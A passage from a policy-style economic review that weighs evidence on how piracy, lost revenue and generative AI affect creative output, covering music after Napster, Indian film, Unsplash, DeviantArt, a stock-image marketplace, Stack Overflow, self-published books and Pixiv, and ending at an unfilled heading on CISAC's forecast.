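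ln *s*(*t*, *v*) = *f*(*t* − *v*) + *μ*(*v*),

where *s* is the share of music released in year *v* among everything played or sold in year *t*, *f* captures the normal decline with age, and *μ* is the quality of that year's music. Songs lose about three quarters of their airplay in ten years.

None of the indices fell after Napster. The critics' index had been declining before 1999 and then stopped. Its level after 1999 was about a fifth below the average since 1960, mostly because critics rate music from around 1970 so highly. Both usage-based indices rose substantially, and the one for airplay returned to its mid-1970s level. In a companion paper, Waldfogel found no sign that the number of new recordings or new artists had changed.

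Critics' lists cover only the best-known records (500 albums account for three quarters of the entries for the 2000s), so they would not show a fall in the number of decent but obscure ones. The airplay index would also rise if stations simply came to prefer recent music. But the three indices rely on quite different people, and the RIAA's prediction implied that at least one of them would fall.

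### Falling costs

As revenue fell after 1999, recording, promoting and distributing music also became much cheaper. Software costing about $100 could turn a home computer into a studio. Promoting a hit single on the radio in the 1980s cost about $150,000, while an artist in 2010 could put a song on iTunes for $9.99 and hope that listeners would find it on YouTube or internet radio. Independent labels, which have less money than the majors, benefited from the lower costs. Their share of America's 200 top-selling albums of the year rose from 1.5% in 2002 to 7.5% in 2010.

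Suppose an album costs $40,000 to make and release and brings in $50,000. If piracy halves the revenue to $25,000, nobody will make it for the money. But if the cost has meanwhile dropped to $15,000, the album earns the same $10,000 profit as before. It would be wrong to conclude from its release that income doesn't matter to musicians. At the lower cost and without piracy, the profit would have been $35,000, and other albums might have been worth making too.

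Waldfogel acknowledges that he had no comparison group of musicians who got the cheap technology without the piracy, so he could not estimate the effect of Napster alone. His evidence counts against the forecast that the supply of new music would dry up, but it doesn't measure how much piracy by itself changed that supply. He also warned that the result might not hold for films, which cost far more to make.

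*Piracy and Copyright Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Danaher, Smith and Telang, reviews the research and concludes that the vast majority of studies found significant harm to sales from piracy. Its claim that piracy also harms the creation of new work rests on economic reasoning that assumes other conditions stay the same, and in music they did not.

### Indian films under video and cable piracy

Rahul Telang and Joel Waldfogel, in *Piracy and New Product Creation* (2014), study Indian film because piracy arrived there without cheaper production. They describe how video recorders spread in the 1980s. By the end of the decade India had about 60,000 video parlours, where people paid to watch a tape, and 30,000 cassette libraries. Almost all of them dealt in pirated films. In the 1990s, small cable operators took over. More than 30,000 competed for customers, typically showing two or three unlicensed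 films a day, many of them still in cinemas.

The authors could not count pirated viewings, so they looked for piracy's effect on revenue. They compared Hindi films of similar appeal, judged by IMDb user ratings, and found that the films earned less between 1985 and 2000 than the long-run trend predicted. They report a shortfall of 38% to 50%, depending on the method, but these figures are differences in logarithms, which convert to falls of 31% to 40%.

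The number of new Indian films grew steadily from 1960 to 1985, fell until the late 1990s, and recovered after 2000, as revenue did. India has no single reliable count of films, partly because the censors' totals include dubbed versions. Telang and Waldfogel therefore used four counts, and all four show this pattern. Ratings of the top films also fell, so producers were not making up for the smaller number of films with better ones. India's population and economy kept growing during this time, and film production in the United States, Britain and France rose steadily.

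Most of the study's estimates of the supply elasticity lie between 0.5 and 0.7, so 10% less revenue means 5% to 7% fewer films. The full range is 0.14 to 0.79, and the lowest estimates come from the IMDb count. Digitopoly's *Piracy Undermining Content Creation* (2014), a blog post about the study, says that before it one could see harm from piracy "everywhere except in the evidence about content creation".

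This is the best evidence that lost income reduces creative work, although it has weaknesses. The elasticities come from comparing two national series over fifty years, so any other slow change with the same timing would distort them. Ordinary television was also spreading in the 1980s and gave families a legal reason to stay at home. That weakens the claim that piracy caused the loss of income, but it does less to weaken the claim that producers made fewer films because of that loss.

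### Costs and the response to lost revenue

Indian film revenue fell between 1985 and 2000, and nothing made films cheaper to produce, whereas musicians' revenue and costs both fell after 1999. An Indian film cost about $380,000 on average in 2010, which is low for a film but much more than a home studio. The simplest rule these cases suggest is that lost income does the most damage to work that is expensive to make.

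Hollywood doesn't fit that rule well. American producers spent $9.2 billion on 754 films in 2010, or about $12 million each (Telang and Waldfogel give $15 million), yet the number of films from the major studios barely responds to revenue.

| | Revenue | Costs | New work |
|---|---|---|---|
| US recorded music, 1999–2013 | Down 70% | Fell sharply | No fall in number or quality up to about 2010 |
| Indian films, 1985–2000 | Down 31–40% per film | No offsetting fall | Fewer films, with lower ratings |
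| Major Hollywood studios, 1980 to mid-2000s | More than quadrupled | Rose with revenue | From about 175 to 205 films a year |

Telang and Waldfogel put Hollywood's elasticity at about 0.05. They suggest that cinemas had room for only so many big releases, and that much of the extra money went to stars, who could demand more because films were expected to earn more. If so, studios might respond to a fall in revenue by paying stars less and making about as many films. Indian producers had smaller budgets and probably less room to cut costs this way, so they had to make fewer films.

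A better rule would be that output falls when the cost of a work must be paid up front, isn't falling, and can't be negotiated down. The average budget is only a rough guide to whether these conditions hold. The rule's predictions also change over time. Since about 2005, cameras and editing have become much cheaper, and the number of independent American films has grown roughly tenfold. INSEAD Knowledge, summarizing Waldfogel's research on film, says that these savings counteract the harm from piracy. Telang and Waldfogel doubt that a shock like India's would have the same effect in the United States today.

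### Stricter enforcement and licensed services

Governments first tried to recover the lost revenue by enforcing copyright. France and Sweden passed laws against file sharing, and sales rose when the laws were announced. According to Peukert's summary of studies of both countries, the gains typically disappeared within six months. Lawsuits against individual file sharers did not curb piracy either, and when courts or police shut down a pirate site, others soon replaced it. In India, the Mumbai High Court ruled in 1989 that cable operators needed permission to show films, but many carried on without it for years.

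Peukert regards licensed digital services as the turning point. Apple's iTunes store began selling single songs cheaply in 2003, and Spotify later offered a large catalogue by subscription. Peukert cites evidence that such services drew people away from piracy. Unlicensed music listening has fallen continuously since 2010, while piracy of films and television has been slower to decline.

Revenue took longer to recover. iTunes made labels sell songs separately, so fans no longer had to buy an album to get one song, and inflation-adjusted American revenue kept falling steeply for years after the store opened. Streaming and subscriptions passed 5% of American consumer spending on recorded music in 2011 and reached 14% in 2013. Over those years the fall in revenue almost stopped, at about 70% below the 1999 level. The timing suggests that streaming helped, though the recession that began in 2008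 was also easing.

Indian film revenue recovered after 2000 in a similar way. The government strengthened copyright law in the 1990s and producers won court orders against cable pirates. But in the same period shopping malls opened comfortable multiplex cinemas, Indians abroad became a paying audience and television channels began to bid for films. Telang and Waldfogel can't separate the effects of these changes. In both industries, though, revenue improved once people had a legal product they wanted to pay for, and there is little sign that enforcement alone would have achieved this.

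### What carries over to AI

AI cuts the cost of creative work, as digital recording did. Peukert cites an experiment in which AI cut the time spent on professional writing tasks by about 40%. Waldfogel's evidence suggests that writers and musicians could lose income and still produce as much as before, so a fall in earnings is not enough to support a forecast that output will collapse.

File sharing and AI compete with creators in different ways. People who pirated an album wanted that musician's work, and they couldn't pirate the next one until the musician had made it. The musicians who were losing sales also got the cheap software. Generative AI can supply a new song without a musician, so it competes with work that people have not yet made. A songwriter who saves time with AI has rivals who save time too, so prices may fall until the songwriter is no better off.

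The Indian case suggests that harm is more likely where AI draws away a creator's buyers without lowering the creator's costs. AI may save a newspaper time in writing up a trial, but the newspaper still has to pay a reporter to attend. If readers get the story from a chatbot, the newspaper is in much the same position as an Indian film producer in 1990. An illustrator who uses AI to halve the time each picture takes is closer to a musician in 2005, though the illustrator also faces new rivals.

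Researchers will also find it harder to measure the result. Waldfogel asked whether listeners were still getting good new music, which doesn't depend on who made it. A similar index today could rise because people like AI music, even while human musicians were giving up. That might be fine for listeners, but it would not be for a developer who needs a steady supply of human work to train on, or for anyone who values human creation for its own sake.

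None of these studies tests the claim that unpaid training reduces creation. They offer evidence about what happens when creators lose income, but people who cite them against unpaid training still have to show that the training, or the output it makes possible, takes income away from creators.

The evidence on enforcement is the least applicable to AI training. French and Swedish officials were trying to change the habits of millions of households, whereas a rule on training would apply mainly to a limited number of companies, which courts can find and fine. However, a company can move its training to another country more easily than a household can relocate.

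## The Unsplash photographers whose pictures were released for AI training

The photographers who use Unsplash are closer to the present dispute than the musicians and film producers who lost income to file sharing, because their work was released for AI training. Unsplash is a website where members post pictures that anyone may use free of charge. In the summer of 2020 it released 25,000 of those pictures as a dataset for AI development, including commercial development, and left other members' pictures out. Christian Peukert, Florian Abeillon and three colleagues treated this as a natural experiment in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024, revised June 2025). Their paper is the most direct test so far of the claim that creators withdraw when their work trains AI.

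### How Unsplash chose the pictures

Unsplash used a database query to draw the 25,000 pictures from its curated nature photographs. Photographers did not apply to be in the dataset, so the release did not separate keen members from those already losing interest. One person with a good picture of a forest could easily be included and another left out. Because the choice was close to arbitrary, any later difference between photographers who were included and those who were left out is more likely to be a reaction to the release.

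The study compares 8,298 photographers who had at least one picture in the dataset with 3,754 who had none. Like Giorcelli and Moser's opera study, it subtracts one group's change from the other's. According to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from Esade, the business school where one co-author works, the two groups had behaved similarly before the release.

The selection of pictures was more arbitrary than the selection of photographers, because photographers with more eligible pictures were more likely to have one included. If each eligible picture had a 10% chance of inclusion, a photographer with two would have a 19% chance of having at least one in the dataset, and a photographer with twenty would have an 88% chance. The photographers in the dataset were therefore probably more prolific, on average, than the others. Subtracting one group's change from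 the other's removes any fixed difference between the groups, but it doesn't help if prolific photographers tend to slow down more than others for reasons unrelated to the dataset.

### What the photographers did

Few photographers left Unsplash altogether. About 4% of the accounts with a picture in the dataset disappeared, compared with about 3% of other accounts. Pictures in the dataset were more likely to stay on the site than other pictures, perhaps because deleting a photo doesn't remove the copies developers have already downloaded.

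The larger response was in new uploads. Photographers in the dataset uploaded 37% to 38% fewer pictures a month than they would have if their uploads had followed the other group's trend. Professionals and more successful photographers cut back more than amateurs, and people with several pictures in the dataset cut back more than people with one. The gap widened after August 2022, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions.

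The new pictures also became a little more alike, judging by their keywords. Esade reports an estimate that the release made new pictures about 4% less varied over three years, and 2.5% more repetitive. These changes are small compared with the fall in uploads, and may have more to do with who was still uploading than with photographers choosing more familiar subjects.

### Where the 40% and the 20% come from

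Summaries of the study usually say that uploads fell by about 40%. Peukert himself, in the analysis for the European Parliament, puts the decline at roughly 20%. The appendix to that analysis shows where the smaller number comes from. It uses a version of the estimate that divides the time since the release into two periods, before and after August 2022. Uploads start at 2.9038, fall by 1.0056 after the release, and fall by another 0.4054 after August 2022. Peukert divides the last of these drops by the level that uploads had already reached:

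0.4054 / (2.9038 − 1.0056) = 0.214.

The 20% is only the further fall after image generators became widely available, measured from a level that was already much lower. The first drop was 35% of the starting level, and the two drops together were 49% of it.

| Fall in uploads | What the figure measures |
|---|---|
| 37–38% | Average effect over the whole period after the release |
| 35% | Effect between the release and August 2022, calculated from the appendix |
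| 21% | Further fall after August 2022, as a share of the uploads that remained |
| 49% | Both falls together, as a share of the starting level |

The larger figures are better estimates of how much the release reduced uploads. The 21% measures only how much more these photographers held back once the public could use AI to make pictures.

The split also shows that most of the fall came early. In 2020 a customer could not type a description and get a usable stock photo, so competition from AI images can't explain a 35% drop over the next two years. Photographers may have objected to the use of their pictures for AI training, or expected the competition before it arrived. Part of the drop may also have had nothing to do with AI.

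### Counting uploads or comparing proportions

That possibility deserves attention because the result depends on whether the model measures changes in the number of uploads or in proportions. The figure of 37–38% comes from a model that uses numbers. Suppose the photographers in the dataset had been uploading four pictures a month and the others two, and then everybody lost interest and halved their uploads. The first group's uploads would drop by two pictures a month and the second group's by one. A model based on numbers would wrongly attribute the extra drop of one picture, a quarter of what the first group used to upload, to the release. A model based on proportions would correctly show that the release had no effect.

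Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, compares proportions. An appendix to *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* includes a plain Poisson estimate that is close to zero and not statistically significant.

This doesn't prove that the release had no effect. Nobody can observe how the photographers in the dataset would have behaved without it, and either model could be the better guide. The similar behaviour of the two groups beforehand is weaker evidence than it seems, because steady uploads in both groups would fit both models. Photographers with several pictures in the dataset reacted more strongly, but they were probably prolific, and prolific photographers lose more uploads when they slow down. The release probably did put some photographers off, and similar reactions to AI among artists on other sites are one reason to think so. But the evidence for a fall as large as 40%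 is weaker than the summaries suggest.

### If Unsplash released everything

According to the paper's introduction, releasing the whole catalogue would halve the supply of new pictures, but the paper's detailed calculation gives a 39% reduction. Both figures are based on the assumption that the site's other members would react like the photographers in the study, and there are reasons to think the estimates could be too high or too low.

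Photographers outside the dataset may have worried that their pictures would be next. If they cut back too, the comparison understates the effect. Releasing everything would also expose a photographer's entire portfolio, whereas many people in the study had only one picture released. But the photographers in the study had work in a curated collection, and the more successful ones reacted more strongly, so a typical member might care less. Some might also mind less if the site treated everyone the same.

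A drop in uploads would shrink the site's total collection by a much smaller percentage, at least over the first few years. Drawing on the study, Peukert estimates that new uploads were adding about 52% to the site's pictures every three years. At that rate, a site with 100 pictures would have 152 after three years. It would have about 132 if uploads fell by 39%, which is 13% less, and 126 if they fell by half, which is 17% less. A developer who wanted a large general collection of photographs would barely notice for some time, but one who needed pictures of new phones or this year's fashions would notice much sooner.

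### Fewer uploads or fewer photographs

Unsplash's licence already let anyone use contributors' pictures for free, so the release did not deprive photographers of a fee. Nor did Unsplash pay one group for AI training and not the other. Because nobody's pay changed, the study can't supply an elasticity like the one Telang and Waldfogel estimated for Indian films. It also doesn't show whether a photographer who stops uploading out of annoyance would come back for $50, for a credit and an apology, or not at all.

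Esade acknowledges that nobody asked the photographers for their reasons, but suggests that money mattered because photographers with pictures in the dataset were three times as likely as others to join Unsplash+, the site's paid service. But Unsplash+ also promises that nobody will use its images for AI training, so a photographer who joined may have wanted money, protection from AI training, or both. To measure the response to pay, a site would have to release the work of two similar groups of photographers and pay only one of them.

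Many of these photographers also show their work on Instagram, and the study found no significant change in what they posted there. Their Instagram posts should have risen if they had moved their pictures there from Unsplash, and fallen if they had lost interest in photography. The simplest reading is that they kept taking photographs much as before but gave fewer of them to Unsplash. A photographer loses very little by keeping some pictures off a free stock site.

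Instagram is still an imperfect measure of how much somebody photographs, since people post only some of their pictures and may choose different ones for Instagram than for a stock library. A photographer could have stopped taking stock pictures, which have few other uses, and kept posting pictures that attract followers. The study doesn't rule this out, but it gives no evidence that it happened.

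This limits how well the result supports warnings like the Australian Publishers Association's that weaker copyright would mean fewer new titles. An amateur withholding a finished picture is different from a publisher declining to commission a book. The result is more relevant to developers, since a legal right to copy is of little use for pictures that people no longer post.

### The image generator on DeviantArt

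DeviantArt, one of the largest websites for sharing art, gave its members a more abrupt reason to leave when it launched an image generator called DreamUp on 11 November 2022. By default, it put every artwork on the site into the generator's training data. Artists could opt out, but many were furious that they had to. The site reversed the default after two days. By then some members had closed their accounts or stopped posting, and in January 2023 a group of artists sued DeviantArt and the AI companies Stability AI and Midjourney.

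In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2024) studied artists whose work had appeared in DeviantArt's daily featured section before 2021 and who did not use AI themselves. Lin compared 4,388 digital artists, who draw with software such as Photoshop, with 559 craft artists, who make things like jewellery and dolls by hand and post photographs of them. DreamUp could produce a dragon in a digital painter's style but couldn't make a necklace. Lin counted how many works each artist published per month from January 2021 to December 2023.

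In Lin's Poisson model, digital artists published 21% fewer works after the launch than they would have if their output had followed the same trend as craft artists'. In a model that counts works, the fall was 12% and not statistically significant. Versions that limit the influence of unusual artists give falls of 10% to 19%. All of Lin's estimates show a fall, and the largest comes from the Poisson model, whereas on Unsplash the Poisson model showed no effect and the model that counts uploads showed a large one.

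Lin began collecting data about ten months after the launch. The data therefore omit artists who had deleted their accounts by then, which makes the fall look smaller than it was. Craft artists published slightly more after the launch, which widens the gap between them and digital artists and makes the fall look larger than it was. The estimate also leaves out artists who took up AI, about 11% of Lin's wider sample. Established artists in that group published 55% to 60% more than before, so the site's total new art fell by a smaller percentage than its new human-made art.

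Lin also tracked 1,467 of the artists on Instagram. The digital artists among them published about 24% fewer works on DeviantArt, while their Instagram posts fell by 6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lin concludes that they published less on DeviantArt without producing less. That is probably right, but the margin of error around the 6% runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 8%, so a moderate drop in production is still possible.

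If artists were keeping their best pieces away from DreamUp, the works they posted only on Instagram should have become more popular relative to those they posted on both sites. Lin found no such change, and the better artists did not hold back more than the rest. On Unsplash, by contrast, the more successful photographers reacted most, so it isn't clear whether a developer should expect to lose the best material first.

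The effect of DreamUp is hard to isolate because Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had all opened to the public in the previous four months, and digital artists had reason to fear those too. But a general fear of image generators would presumably have made artists more careful on Instagram as well, and the evidence that it did is weak, so their anger seems to have been mostly about DeviantArt.

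### Lofter and Graffiti Kingdom

A few months later, in March 2023, the Chinese art site Lofter also launched an image generator. According to Lin, an early version of a study by Huang, Fu and Ghose found that Lofter's artists then published 40% to 50% fewer works, with a steeper fall among prolific artists and those also active on other sites. Lofter removed the generator, but the artists did not return to their old rate of posting.

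Artists who don't come back after the cause of their complaint is gone may have stopped trusting the site, in which case a later payment might not bring them back either. They may also have settled somewhere else in the meantime, or been discouraged by the generators still available elsewhere.

The published version, *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, adds that artists on another Chinese site, Graffiti Kingdom, became more active after it banned AI-generated art. Fu (2026) says in a conference summary of the work that this was so "at least in the short term". The contrast makes it less likely that Lofter's artists were simply tired of posting. But artists who are active on several sites can move their work between them, so Graffiti Kingdom may have gained work that would otherwise have been posted elsewhere.

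These artists were worried about more than training. The summary by NYU Stern, the business school where Fu works, lists their main concerns as being replaced, the low quality of AI art and copyright infringement. Competition from AI images can reduce uploads even if a site doesn't change how it treats its members' work as training data. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found that illustrators on the site Pixiv cut their uploads more if AI images had flooded the characters they drew, such as Pokémon. These illustrators also began drawing a wider range of characters and avoided tags common on AI images.

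| Site | What the site did | Fall in uploads | Activity elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplash, 2020 | Released some members' pictures for AI training | 37–38%, or about zero in a plain Poisson model | No significant change on Instagram |
| DeviantArt, 2022 | Launched a generator and used all members' work for training by default | 21%, or 12% when counting works | No significant change on Instagram |
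| Lofter, 2023 | Launched a generator | 40–50% in an early version | Steeper fall among artists active on other sites |

Only the Unsplash study compares people whose own work went into the training data with people whose work did not. On DeviantArt both groups' work went in, so Lin's comparison reflects how much more the digital artists minded than the other group, or how much more they had to fear. DeviantArt's members also got a new competitor the same day the news about training came out. Unsplash's members had no such competitor for two years, so the Unsplash study isolates the effect of training better than the others, despite its statistical problems.

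### How alike the studies really are

Peukert compares these studies with one by Goldberg and Lam, about a stock photo marketplace that began accepting AI images, and calls it striking that they all find effects of a similar size. The similarity depends partly on which figures he picks. Lin's 21% is the highest of six estimates for all the artists in that study. Peukert's 21% for Unsplash is only the extra fall after August 2022, and his own paper puts the whole effect at nearly twice that. The early Lofter estimate was about twice as high too. The effects are all in the same direction, but they range in size from about a tenth to a half.

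Peukert also describes Lin's result as a reduction in "digital content production", but Lin tested that reading with evidence from Instagram, which counts against it. He then infers that creators who expect uncompensated use make less and worse work, although he concedes that none of the studies can establish an economic motive. That inference matters because he relies on the Unsplash figure when he argues for a compulsory licence. Such a licence would pay artists without asking them, so an artist on DeviantArt who is angry about not being asked could still object to it. An illustrator on Pixiv who is losing viewers to AI pictures of Pokémon would still have to compete with those pictures after being paid.

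## AI output on an image marketplace, on Stack Overflow and in the book trade

AI output can displace creators' work whether or not developers pay for training data, so the claim that it reduces creators' income and leads them to produce less needs separate evidence.

### AI pictures in a stock-image marketplace

In December 2022 one of the largest stock-image companies announced that it would let artists sell pictures made with AI. Its customers, mostly businesses and journalists, pay a subscription to use a set number of pictures, and the artist receives 33% of the net price of each. The policy took effect six months later. Artists had to label every picture made even partly with AI, and they could not use AI for pictures of real brands such as Tesla or Starbucks, because the company was worried about copyright.

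Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used the ban on AI pictures of brands as a natural experiment. They treated each narrow search term, such as "road rage", as a small market, and collected 3.3 million pictures from 1,841 of these markets. In 395 of them the search term was a brand, so the ban kept AI pictures out. They compared those markets with the rest, before and after the announcement. A British government assessment of copyright policy uses their results. The table shows their estimates beside newer ones from Goldberg (2026), *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, the abstract of a talk on a later version of the paper.

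| Change relative to brand markets | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Artists uploading them | −22% | −29% |
| Sales of them | −32% | −28% |
| All pictures | +119% | +136% |
| All active artists | +89% | +47% |
| All sales | +48% | +82% |

Both versions show the marketplace growing while artists who worked without AI did worse. The evidence for the artists' losses is stronger than the evidence for the growth. Goldberg and Lam could see whether a picture had ever sold but not when, so they assumed that every sale came in the first month. When they spread sales over later months, the rise in total sales shrank from 48% to 13%, while the fall for pictures made without AI stayed at about a third.

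Much of the fall in uploads came in the six months between the policy's announcement and its start, when artists uploaded 14% fewer pictures made without AI. They may have expected the competition or resented the decision, as the Unsplash photographers may have done two years earlier.

The brand markets are not an ideal comparison. Before the change, 82% of new pictures there had sold, against 24% elsewhere, so the method relies heavily on the two groups following the same trend, as they did before the change. Artists who left the site because of AI would also have stopped uploading pictures of brands, which would make the estimated fall too small. The estimate would be too large if artists switched from subjects such as tennis balls to brands such as Tesla. Goldberg and Lam got similar results when they gave more weight to the brand markets whose pictures looked least like those in the other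 markets.

The 22% to 29% drop in artists working without AI includes those who switched entirely to it, as well as those who left. On Pixiv, fewer than 0.5% of established creators took up AI as their main tool. If stock artists were similar, most of the drop came from artists who left or stopped uploading.

In the 2026 figures, 29% fewer artists uploaded 15% fewer pictures and made 28% fewer sales. The average remaining artist therefore uploaded about a fifth more pictures than the average artist had before, but made about the same number of sales. Those who stayed may have been working harder for the same money. Or they may always have been more prolific than those who left, in which case their own sales had fallen.

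### Quality and variety

Goldberg and Lam measured quality with a model trained on earlier sales to predict, from a picture alone, whether it would sell. On that measure, the quality of new pictures rose by about 1% overall and by about 0.2% for those made without AI. Goldberg puts the gains at 10% and 2%. Both versions attribute the gains to weaker artists leaving. That can't be the full explanation, because sales of pictures made without AI also became concentrated among fewer artists, which suggests that some of those who left had been selling a fair amount.

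The variety of pictures rose overall but fell slightly among those made without AI. The size of the rise is uncertain because the 2025 paper's introduction puts it at 28% to 35%, while its detailed results imply about 6%. In 2025, Goldberg and Lam stressed that artists used AI to make kinds of pictures the site had lacked. Goldberg's newer abstract instead describes AI pictures as heavily concentrated in a few areas, with the remaining artists moving into niches.

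The 2025 paper also warns that niche markets are especially at risk, but it estimates that uploads of pictures made without AI fell less in small markets (13%) than in large ones (25%). AI pictures multiplied fastest in the small markets, so they came to dominate there without driving out as many artists.

Buyers got more pictures to choose from and bought more of them, so they probably gained. The argument that AI "expands the pie" is true of this marketplace, but the artists who worked without AI still ended up with about 30% fewer sales.

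### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask technical questions and volunteers answer them. Nobody pays the contributors, so a change in copyright income cannot explain a change in what they post. Weekly posts had been falling for years, from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, and fell to 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

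Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, separated ChatGPT's effect from the older decline by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, and two were mathematics sites, because the free version was then poor at mathematics. Relative to these sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by 15% on average over the six months after ChatGPT's release, and by 25% at the end. The true effect was probably larger, since some people in Russia and China got around the block. The comparison stops at May 2023 because good models then reached the other sites' users too. By May 2024, Stack Overflow was down to 30,000 posts a week.

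Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also found a marked fall in Stack Overflow questions when they compared 50 popular topics with the same months a year earlier. They estimated that visits to the site fell by about 12% relative to the traffic predicted from a weighted mix of other large websites. Reddit's programming communities, which cover many of the same topics, showed no decline. Burtch and colleagues think this is because people go to Reddit partly for company, which ChatGPT replaces less well than it does correct answers.

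Some contributors may have been protesting against the use of their posts for AI training, like the artists on DeviantArt, but the pattern fits substitution better. In both studies, activity fell most on widely used programming languages and tools, for which ChatGPT had the most training data. AI developers had also trained models on Reddit posts, and programmers there kept posting.

### Are the remaining questions better?

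Researchers agree that activity fell but disagree about what happened to quality. In *Heterogeneous Effects of Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) on Knowledge Seeking*, Quinn and Gutt (2025) sorted users of Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, by how often they had asked questions. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where both work, casual users asked fewer but more complex questions, while the complexity of frequent users' questions did not change. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* reports a substantial rise in average quality.

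| Study | Fall in activity | Quality of what remained |
|---|---|---|
| Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Posts down 15% on average, 25% after six months | Little change in votes |
| Burtch and colleagues | Marked fall in questions, visits down 12% | Questions contain more long words |
| Quinn and Gutt | Casual users' questions down 18% | Casual users' questions more complex |
| *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* | Questions down 14% on average, 28% by May 2023 | Higher average quality |

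The measures differ, and both are crude. Users judge a question by the standards they expect of the site, so votes might not change even if every question became harder. The other measure counts words of six or more letters, but a question isn't hard just because it contains the word "function".

The average quality of questions can also rise without anyone asking better ones. If people post 100 questions, 40 easy and 60 hard, and then take 25 of the easy ones to ChatGPT, the share of hard questions rises from 60% to 80%, though their number is still 60. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* attributes part of the improvement to this kind of sorting, and part to people who use ChatGPT to save time and then write better questions.

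A developer looking for training data would care more about the number of hard questions and good answers than about the average post. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced and expert users cut their answers more than their questions. They suggest that answering brings less recognition when fewer people visit. Losing these answers is more worrying for a developer than losing easy questions, because the answers contain the expertise.

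The studies also differ on who left. Burtch and colleagues found that newer users did, whereas del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time users fell by only 8%, compared with about 22% for people who had posted between 1 and 100 times. Part of the conflict may come from how the papers classify users. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* uses the age of the account, and *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* uses the number of earlier posts. Someone who joined in 2015 and has posted five times is an old user in the first paper and an inexperienced one in the second.

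### Gans's model of contributors and AI

*Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (Gans 2024) uses an economic model to examine whether AI could eventually run short of new material by drawing people away from the sites it learns from, and concludes that this is unlikely. In the model, people contribute to a shared resource because they want it to exist, but each is tempted to leave the work to others. When an AI trained on their contributions can supply similar ones, people make contributions that take more effort, and the overall quality of human and AI contributions together is higher than it was with humans alone.

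For example, if AI will explain how to sort a list, a volunteer who wants a good programming site gains nothing by explaining it again. Somebody still needs to write up obscure bugs, and the volunteer can now improve the site only by doing that kind of harder work.

The evidence that questions became more complex fits this result, and a fall in the number of posts doesn't contradict it, because the result is about quality. The fall in experts' answers doesn't fit well, since those answers take more effort and should have held up. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the model assumes AI output is added to the shared resource. ChatGPT gives its answers privately, and Stack Overflow effectively banned AI-written posts within a week of ChatGPT's release, so the site lost the easy contributions without gaining AI ones. Real contributors also want an audience, and Stack Overflow was losing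 its readers.

Gans also finds that a platform that pays for contributions gets less for its money once AI can supply similar ones. If that is right, sites like Stack Overflow would find it expensive to make up for their lost posts by paying contributors.

### Books since 2022

Self-publishing a book requires little besides the time to write it, and language models have cut that time drastically. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* shows new e-books on Amazon rising from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, using figures from Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel. Their 2026 paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, reports that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text, and that readers used these books less than others.

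The average book got worse, judging by sales ranks, star ratings and number of ratings. But so many more books came out that the number finding at least a modest readership went up. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus only modestly. In an earlier version of their paper, they put the gain at 7% in 2025.

Authors who were already publishing before language models arrived have released more books since then, and the number they release without AI has been stable. That counts against the forecast that established authors would give up. If 50% to 60% of the books released in late 2025 contained AI text, then 120,000 to 150,000 books a month did not, at least as many as the monthly total in late 2022. This comparison is rough, because AI-detection software makes mistakes and some authors might have published more if language models had not arrived.

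Writers' output can stay stable while their income falls, though, particularly if they write partly for pleasure. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) studies sales, which are closer to a measure of income. It covers 14,419 self-published novels in popular genres, sold on Amazon between 2023 and 2026, none of which disclosed whether they contained AI text. Novels with more than 25% AI text made up a large share of the books and a smaller share of sales, but still sold on a commercial scale. The paper's title borrows the language of market dilution from American litigation.

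Whether other authors lost money depends on whether readers bought the AI romances instead of human-written ones or in addition to them. Both happened on the stock-image marketplace, where total sales grew but human artists sold less. Books may be different, because readers often follow an author they like, whereas a business that needs a picture of a tennis ball probably doesn't care who took it.

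### What creators earn

The stock-image study comes closest to measuring lost earnings. The company charges the same price for every picture, so artists' income from pictures made without AI should have fallen roughly in line with sales of those pictures, by 28% to 32%. This estimate is approximate because Goldberg and Lam counted the pictures that sold at least once, not how many times each one sold.

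The Pixiv study covers the six months after the image generator NovelAI appeared in October 2022. Kim and colleagues compared illustrators with comic artists, whose characters need to look the same from panel to panel, which the generator couldn't manage. In November 2022, 22% of new illustrations on the site were AI-made, compared with 4% of comics. Human illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists', and viewers bookmarked their pictures less. Artists on Pixiv often make money by turning admirers into paying subscribers, so fewer bookmarks probably mean less income later.

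Kim and colleagues' comparison of commercial and other illustrators is weak evidence that lower earnings made artists produce less. If lost income caused the fall in uploads, the artists who sell their work should have cut back most. Kim and colleagues report that they did, with a fall of 14.3% for illustrators who usually linked to commercial websites and 9.4% for others. But each figure is relative to similar comic artists, and comic artists who sold their work increased their uploads by about 12% after the launch relative to other comic artists. Compared directly with other illustrators, commercial illustrators increased their uploads by about 6%, perhaps because they were working harder to keep their income up.

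On Pixiv, illustrators who arrived after the launch and mostly posted AI pictures uploaded about 15 a month, while established illustrators uploaded between one and two. The established illustrators rarely switched to AI, so the savings from it went mainly to their new rivals, unlike the savings from cheap recording software after Napster.

### CISAC's forecast for songwriters

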